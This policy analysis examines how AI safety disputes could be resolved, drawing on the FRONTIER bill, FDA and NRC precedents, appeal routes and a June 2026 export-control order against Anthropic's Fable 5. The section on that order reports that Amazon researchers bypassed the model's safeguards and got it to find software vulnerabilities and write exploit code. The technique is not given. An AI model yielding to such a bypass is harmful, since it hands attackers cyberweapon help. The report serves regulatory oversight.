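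The FRONTIER Act bill sets a much faster timetable for the exchange between a developer and its IVO. Suppose an IVO reviews the biology case and the two sides disagree:

- 1 March (day 0): the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary that the novice trial is too small. It recommends a larger trial and, until the results arrive, stricter refusals.
- 15 March (day 14): the developer must tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. It promises a larger trial by September but refuses to tighten the refusals.
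- 22 March (day 21): the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether this response is adequate. It says no, because the model will remain on sale for six months with the same weakness.
- 31 March (day 30): the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that summarises the findings and includes the IVO's opinion.

On 1 April the model is still on sale. The adverse opinion has brought the disagreement to a government official, who can order another assessment to check the findings or whether the developer has made the fixes. The opinion also helps the IVO defend its licence if the model later proves dangerous. If the IVO believes the risk is catastrophic and imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

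But the opinion does not pause the model or set a date for the fix. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to decide who is right, or even to reply. The Under Secretary must rule within 30 days if an official complains that a developer has blacked out too much of a published report, but the bill sets no such deadline for disputes about whether a safeguard is good enough.

The penalties in the U.S. House of Representatives text do not cover refusing a recommended correction, so refusal does not appear to be a violation in itself. A developer would probably meet its reporting duty by stating that it intends to do nothing.

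Two clauses make this less certain. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations" as though some existed, and it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". The Under Secretary might try to use the second clause to make some fixes compulsory for developers. But that clause is in a list of rules about licensing IVOs, so it may refer only to corrections by the IVO. The bill's list of penalties also doesn't mention breaking such a rule.

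A large developer can also bind itself through its safety framework, because the bill requires it to comply with that framework. If it wrote stricter refusals into the framework and then didn't apply them, it would risk a penalty, as it would if it lied to the Under Secretary about its plans. This sensibly makes an honest refusal legally safer than a false promise, but it may also discourage developers from promising much.

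The public may see only part of the exchange. The bill requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's original report within 30 days, but not the later opinion on the developer's response. Readers could learn that the IVO wanted stricter refusals but not that the developer had rejected the change.

Trahan's planned update would let the government order specific fixes. To settle disputes like this one, it should also set a deadline for an official to either order the fix or explain in writing why it is unnecessary.

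### When a senior official overrules the reviewers

Reviewers may disagree with one another, as the FDA's did in 2016 over eteplirsen. The drug treats some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle and causes early death. Patients have little or no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and the manufacturer, Sarepta, hoped the drug would restore some. The FDA could approve the drug early if its effect on dystrophin was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients.

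An advisory committee voted 7–6 against early approval in April. Sarepta then submitted a better measurement from 12 patients, whose dystrophin had risen by about 0.3% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, who led the office reviewing the drug, thought this far too little to predict a benefit. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, decided it was enough.

FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) includes acting chief scientist Luciana Borio's account of the dispute. Unger complained that in May, before seeing drafts of the final reviews, Woodcock had made clear that she intended to approve the drug. Woodcock replied that she already knew the team's views from many briefings. She signed her decision on 14 July, two days before Unger finished his own. Another reviewer thought Woodcock's draft misjudged the scientific literature but didn't send written comments, because the decision seemed to have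 been made.

Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, appealed and asked for a review of the science, but the appeal board, chaired by Borio, could examine only the process. The board found that Unger had been able to make his case and that the drug centre had considered the relevant evidence, so it advised against sending the decision back.

The board also recognised that this would leave Unger's objection without a formal scientific review at any level. The centre's rules allowed a special panel, normally including one expert from a list the objector supplied. Unger and Woodcock had agreed to skip the panel because it could take another 50 working days and Woodcock had already made up her mind. The board urged the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint experts to do it.

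Califf deferred to Woodcock on 16 September. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he wrote that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved and that the record supported her conclusion. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* reports that he also thought it would be wrong for a political appointee to change her decision. These are respectable reasons, but deferring meant that the dispute had reached the top of the agency without anyone independent ruling on the science.

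Woodcock also had a serious argument for approval. She told the advisory committee that regulators worry about approving a drug that doesn't work but pay little attention to the mistake of rejecting one that does, which hurts patients with a fatal disease most. She accepted more uncertainty because Sarepta would have to run another trial after approval.

Later events weaken that argument. Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that a senior FDA official criticised Sarepta for failing to conduct the trial on time. Lincoln Daily News also quotes Califf's earlier warning that the weaknesses in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent. Yet in 2019 the FDA approved a similar Sarepta drug on the basis of the same protein. The agency had initially refused, but reversed its decision after Sarepta used a formal dispute procedure,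 according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

### The NRC's procedure for differing opinions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure that guarantees the scientific review Unger didn't get. Staff who object to a draft can file a "non-concurrence". After the agency adopts a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC (2023) revised the rules for these opinions partly in response to a study of reprisals and fear of reprisals.

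The objector describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency doesn't change it, and proposes alternatives. A manager may first try to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, a panel, normally of three people, examines the objection. The objector can suggest one of the members. No member may have authority over the objector, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the objector agree on a summary of the issues before the panel starts, which prevents it from answering an easier question instead.

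A senior manager, who is not bound by the panel's report, makes the decision and must give the objector the reasons. Employees who are still dissatisfied can appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official, but contractors can't. The NRC aims to decide the original objection within 135 working days and the appeal within 77. Together that is about ten months, long enough for an AI company to release several models.

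There is little evidence on how well the NRC's process for handling staff objections works. An NRC chart shows no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, but these counts do not show how often the objectors were right. In one well-known case, Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, argued in 2013 that the plant should not run until its owner had dealt with newly studied earthquake risks. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal. Former commissioners, managers and staff were still discussing how to improve the process at a workshop in June 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

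An AI regulator could keep the useful parts and work faster by choosing panel members in advance and giving them ten working days while the model is still on hold. Objections to a draft decision would matter most, because an opinion filed after release may come too late.

### Deciding when the doubt remains

Experts on even a good panel will sometimes disagree. One option is to give every reviewer a veto, so that a specialist who alone understands a problem can't be outvoted. But vetoes also make it more likely that a safe model will be blocked by mistake. If five reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will block it 41% of the time.

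A majority vote almost eliminates that problem, since at least three of the five reviewers would wrongly object less than 1% of the time. But suppose a dangerous model has a subtle flaw that each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing. The model would be stopped 83% of the time if any one reviewer could veto it, but only 16% of the time if a majority had to object. Both calculations are rough because reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent. Reviewers also talk to each other, so one who finds the flaw may persuade the rest. Still, a majority vote is a poor way to handle a flaw that only one reviewer is qualified to see.

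A vote can also hide what people disagreed about. Three of the six votes for eteplirsen came from two patient representatives and a consumer representative, who may have given more weight to the patients' need than to the measurements. That is a legitimate choice, but the decision-maker needs to know whether the voters disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

A better rule is for one named official to decide and give written reasons. This makes someone accountable and allows a single strong objection to outweigh four weak approvals. The eteplirsen case suggests that the official should read the final objections before deciding and answer each important one. It also suggests that an official who has already championed one side, as Woodcock had, should hand the decision to someone else, and that an independent panel should examine the science before any appeal, so that whoever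 hears the appeal does not have to rely only on the official's account.

The official could also allow the model with conditions and monitoring. This suits a doubt that only experience can resolve, if any harm in the meantime would be small and reversible. The condition needs a deadline and an automatic consequence, because a promise to produce the evidence later isn't enough, as Sarepta's late trial shows. For example, the developer might let 200 vetted researchers use the model while it runs a larger novice trial, and lose permission for that use if the results aren't ready in six months.

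### Who has to prove what

If the evidence is still inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80% chance that the biology model is acceptably safe, and the law requires 95% confidence from whichever side has the burden. The official must refuse permission if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, but must allow it if the government has to prove that it is dangerous, because the chance of danger is only 20%. Under this standard, the burden decides every case where the chance that the model is safe is between 5% and 95%.

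British nuclear law requires the company to show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, so an unconvinced inspector does not have to prove that the reactor would fail.

However, assigning the burden of proof does not settle how much proof is enough. Sarepta had to prove its case, and Unger and Woodcock agreed that dystrophin had risen slightly. They disagreed about whether such a small rise was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the FDA had never set a threshold. An AI regulator should define its standard before it sees the results, for instance by specifying the largest increase in a novice's chance of success that a trial must be able to rule out.

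The burden of proof in the FRONTIER bill favours release, so an official who was unsure about a model's risk would have to leave it on the market. A developer must show its IVO that it has reduced catastrophic risk enough, but the model can stay on sale even if it doesn't. To stop the model with an emergency order, the government must find an imminent catastrophic risk, and if the developer asks for a hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

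## Appeals, courts and emergency orders

Suppose the official refuses permission for the biology model because only nine people finished the novice trial. The developer may think the official misread the evidence. If the official had allowed the model, an outside scientist might have thought the regulator was too easily satisfied. Depending on the law, the losing side can take its complaint to the regulator's senior staff, a minister, a specialist tribunal or an ordinary court.

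### Four ways to challenge a decision

An internal appeal is usually the quickest way to challenge a regulator's decision. The FDA aims to answer a drug company's formal appeal within 30 days at each level of management. Sarepta won approval for its second drug on appeal about four months after the FDA refused it, and couldn't sell the drug in the meantime. Senior staff can reconsider the science, but they work for the agency that made the decision, and outsiders can't use this procedure.

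British offshore operators can appeal to a minister. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a company can challenge a refusal to accept its safety case or a finding of fact that affects it, so the minister can apparently reopen the merits. The regulator's decision stands during the appeal, so a new installation can't start work while its operator appeals a refusal. This route would be riskier for AI, because a minister trying to attract AI investment would have the kind of conflict of interest that Lord Cullen wanted to remove from offshore safety.

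Specialist tribunals are more independent. A company served with a notice by a British safety inspector has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends a notice that requires improvements, but a notice that prohibits a dangerous activity stays in force unless the tribunal lifts it. The same rules would suit AI, because regulators can usually wait for an appeal before enforcing a demand for better records, but not before enforcing a ban on a dangerous use.

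In 2013 an inspector prohibited the use of stairways and gratings on one of Chevron's North Sea installations because they looked badly corroded. Chevron had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the tribunal hearing Chevron's appeal could take those later tests into account. An AI developer would want the same right, because it could run a larger novice trial after losing the first decision, but Chevron's dispute lasted almost five years.

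Judicial review is narrower. The court asks whether the regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, and normally sends a flawed decision back rather than replacing it. A judge would not decide whether nine finishers were enough. An operator that disagrees with NOPSEMA about a safety case appears to have no appeal on the merits, so it can only submit a better case or ask Australia's Federal Court for judicial review.

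Outsiders can use judicial review too. In March 2022 NOPSEMA accepted an environment plan (a separate document from a safety case) for Santos to drill at the Barossa gas field. Dennis Tipakalippa, a traditional owner from the Tiwi Islands, argued that Santos had not consulted his people. A court set aside NOPSEMA's acceptance that September, and Santos, which had already started drilling, had to stop.

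| Route | Who can use it | Merits reopened? | Time | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal (FDA) | The company | Yes | 30-day goal at each level | Drug stays off the market |
| Minister (UK offshore) | Mainly the company | Apparently | Varies | Refusal stands |
| Tribunal (UK safety notices) | Whoever receives the notice | Yes, with new evidence | Months, or years with further appeals | A prohibition stands; an improvement notice doesn't |
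| Judicial review (NOPSEMA) | The company or an affected outsider | No | About six months from acceptance to judgment for Barossa | Decision stands unless the court suspends it |

### Outsiders at the Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards

Tipakalippa could challenge the way NOPSEMA reached its decision, but not its engineering judgement. American nuclear law gives outsiders more scope to challenge. Since 1962 the NRC and its predecessor have used Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, which normally consist of a lawyer and two technical experts. People whose interests a licence may affect can ask a board for a hearing, and for a new reactor the NRC generally presumes that anyone living within 50 miles has such an interest.

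An objector must submit at least one specific "contention" with supporting facts or expert opinion. A general claim that nuclear power is dangerous is not specific enough. In the biology case, an objector could probably submit the contention that "a trial with nine finishers could miss a doubling of the success rate". Once the board admits a contention, the company has to prove its side. The losing party can ask the NRC's commissioners to review the result, and then go to a federal appeals court.

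Licensing boards rarely refuse a licence outright, but one did in January 1984. It refused to let the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois operate because it had lost confidence in how the owner supervised its contractors' quality checks. The local League of Women Voters was among the objectors. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the licensing board approved the plant in October after further inspections.

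Other cases took much longer. Private Fuel Storage applied in 1997 to store spent fuel in Utah, near a route that F-16 fighters used. In 2003 a board found that the chance of a plane crashing into the site was above the limit of one in a million a year. In 2005, after hearing evidence that many crashes would not breach the storage casks, a board ruled two to one for the company. The NRC issued the licence in 2006, but nobody built the site.

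Whether a nuclear plant can run during a hearing depends on what the company has asked for. A new reactor normally can't start until the hearing ends. Indian Point, near New York City, kept running for years after its original licences expired because its owner had applied for renewal in time. Since 1983, the NRC has also been able to make a licence amendment effective before the hearing if the change involves no significant new hazard. A similar rule could let an AI developer release a minor update while an objector contests it.

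The test for who counts as affected would be harder to copy. A frontier model has no equivalent of the 50-mile radius, so either everyone could object or nobody could. A regulator might instead admit anyone whose objection is specific enough, but limit the number of hearings on each model and combine similar objections. It would also have to show some objectors confidential evidence. Even with those limits, a hearing could take several months, which may be longer than the model is in use. The procedure therefore probably suits arguments that a developer will reuse, such as its general case for containing dangerous models.

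### The aspartame board

The FDA tried a more scientific kind of hearing in 1980. In 1974 it had approved aspartame, a sweetener made by the American company G.D. Searle, for use in some foods. John Olney, a neuroscientist, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. The parties agreed to put the dispute to a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of outside scientists that would question witnesses more as scientists do at a meeting than as lawyers do in court. The FDA suspended the approval in 1975 because it doubted Searle's research records, which took years to check.

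Three scientists finally heard the evidence over three days in early 1980. They had to decide whether aspartame could damage the brain, whether it might cause brain tumours, and what the FDA should do. That autumn they rejected the claim about brain damage. But they thought the rat studies could not rule out a risk of tumours, and they advised the FDA to withhold approval until after more animal tests.

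Arthur Hull Hayes, the FDA's new commissioner, overruled the board in July 1981. He thought it had misjudged how often such rats develop brain tumours anyway, and relied also on a Japanese rat study that it had not considered. The board and the commissioner reached opposite conclusions under the same legal standard, which required Searle to show a reasonable certainty of no harm.

Hayes was probably right about the sweetener. The FDA and other food regulators still consider it safe at permitted intakes, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "possibly carcinogenic" in 2023 on limited evidence. In 1987 the Government Accountability Office found that the FDA had followed the required process. But that process never gave the three scientists who knew the dispute best a chance to assess the Japanese study. An AI regulator that wants to overrule a panel because of new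 evidence should first give the panel a week or two to respond to that evidence.

The board also did little to speed up the decision. Aspartame stayed off the American market for seven years after the first approval, though doubts about Searle's records caused much of that delay. The FDA used the procedure again for the contraceptive Depo-Provera, and that board advised against approval in 1984. The agency has rarely used the procedure since.

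### Kantrowitz's science court

The aspartame board resembled an idea that Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, had proposed in 1967. He thought public arguments about technology went badly because scientists mixed factual claims with their political preferences. In his "science court", scientists on each side would argue about the facts and cross-examine each other. Impartial scientists from neighbouring fields would then publish what they thought was true, and leave the policy to elected officials. In 1976, a presidential advisory group recommended an experiment to test the science court.

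By that standard, the FDA asked its board one question too many. A science court would have reported only how strong the evidence on tumours was. Hayes could still have disagreed, but the public could more easily have seen whether he was disputing the science or accepting more risk.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and the physicist Barry Casper argued that many disputes that look technical are really about who bears the risk and who decides. In the late 1970s, for example, Minnesota farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line, and the governor suggested a science court on its health effects. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line and whether the utilities could take their land. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never sat.

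The criticism also applies to the biology case. A panel could do a good job of deciding whether the trial could have detected a doubling in novices' success, because that is a factual question. But unless the regulator has already set a limit, the panel will also end up deciding whether a doubling is too dangerous to allow, which is not a factual question. With a limit in place, a science court might suit a narrow dispute between a developer and an adversarial team, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to release the model.

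### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

All of these procedures assume that the government explains its decision and leaves some way to contest it. In June 2026 the US government shut down a leading AI model without doing either.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an order to block access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

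The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It also says, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials presented their evidence only verbally.

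Officials give a different account. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed out of line with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The government has not published its evidence, so most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter.

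The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The department cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

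It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, not a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch, partly because Commerce has historically treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, since some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled information. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it.

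Getting a court to answer that question would have been difficult. US Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on hearings and judicial review. Anthropic could probably still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or beyond Commerce's powers, but it chose to comply and negotiate. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated. A week after the suit, the government lifted the controls anyway.

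It did so in two steps, letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised to detect security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). So the order led to a fix, but Anthropic might well have made the same one if officials had sent it the report with a deadline.

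Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that roughly this should have happened. She proposes that the government disclose the flaw in confidence, give the company a set time to repair it, and escalate only if the repair fails. The settlement does not specify what would trigger or end an order against the next developer.

Members of Congress from both parties complained about this. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (US House of Representatives, 2026), two Republicans and two Democrats asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and what would persuade Commerce to relent. Five Democratic senators sent their own letter on 3 August (US Senate, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but objected to standards and decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".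 They feared that customers would switch to Chinese models which Washington couldn't turn off, and asked what notice and what chances for rebuttal and appeal a company could expect next time.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER bill

Jay Obernolte, one of the four who signed the House letter, introduced the FRONTIER bill five weeks later. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. The order must describe the risk and state what would end it.

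Suppose the Secretary serves such an order on 1 June:

- 1 June (day 0): the order takes effect. Congress must receive a copy within three days.
- 11 June (day 10): this is the developer's last chance to ask for a hearing.
- 11 July (day 40): if the developer asked on the last day, the Secretary must have held the hearing and ruled by now.
- 16 July (day 45): the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
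- 13 October (day 134): a final order issued on 15 July lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new written finding.

A provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing, so an early ruling can shorten it. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. A developer that ignores an order risks a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one could go to prison for up to ten years.

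Only the federal district court in Washington could review a final order, with an appeal to the appeals court there. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the bill sets no deadline for a judgment, and suing wouldn't pause the order. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. So the developer would get one hearing on the merits, run by either the Secretary who issued the order or someone the Secretary picked. An independent technical board would be a better choice, and the 30 days would give it time to hear a narrow dispute.

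A provisional order gets even less scrutiny. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review one until the Secretary had issued a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, it seems no court could ever rule on whether it was justified.

The June dispute lasted only 18 days. Under the bill, the Secretary would not have had to rule until day 30, even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day. The bill would still have changed the start of the dispute, because Anthropic would have received the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it in writing, and Congress would have seen them within three days.

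The June order might also have failed the bill's test, even if the government had shown that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have pointed to the other models that did the same thing. That defence might not hold, though, because the bill's separate exclusion for information people can already get elsewhere applies only if they can get it from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

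Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office emphasises in its summary. But this limit would apply only when the government acts because of such a risk. Commerce cited military intelligence in June, and a future administration could do the same and argue that section 8 doesn't apply. Courts would then have to decide what the government's real reason was.

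These procedures offer outsiders little. A customer that loses access can't request the expedited hearing, and a scientist who thinks the Secretary should have stopped a model has no formal way to object.

Other proposals put tighter limits on the government. The Atlantic Council article would require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and to notify Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. The article would also have CAISI make the safety finding and leave enforcement to Commerce's export-control bureau. A War on the Rocks article similarly argues for creating both a credible evaluator and a narrow emergency power, since either is of limited use alone. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice.

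### Who should have to justify an emergency order

The bill requires the Secretary to support the order with "adequate evidence" at the hearing, whereas a safety-case regime puts the burden of proof on the developer.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has most of the evidence, and if the government has to prove danger, a developer can protect itself by not looking hard for risks. Some of the worst risks would also be very hard to prove before they caused harm.

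An emergency order, by contrast, interrupts something that people already depend on, hundreds of millions of them in Anthropic's case. The government presumably acted because it learned something specific, so it should be able to show what that was, while a developer could hardly prove within ten days that no catastrophe was coming. Officials could also use the power against a company they dislike. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic in June, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. If American courts treat a model's output as constitutionally protected speech, they could well also require the government to justify any restriction promptly before a judge.

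The burden may be light. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but federal purchasing rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a hearing officer read it that way, the Amazon report might have been enough to show that the safeguards had failed, though not that a catastrophe was imminent.

The two burdens could apply in sequence. The developer would have to prove its case before release, and the government would have to justify interrupting a model that had passed. If the government succeeded, the developer would have to show that its repair worked before the model returned. The FRONTIER bill includes only the second step, the government's burden to justify an interruption. Its final orders expire after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding of imminent risk, so a developer with a doubtful repair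 could get its model back without showing that the repair worked.
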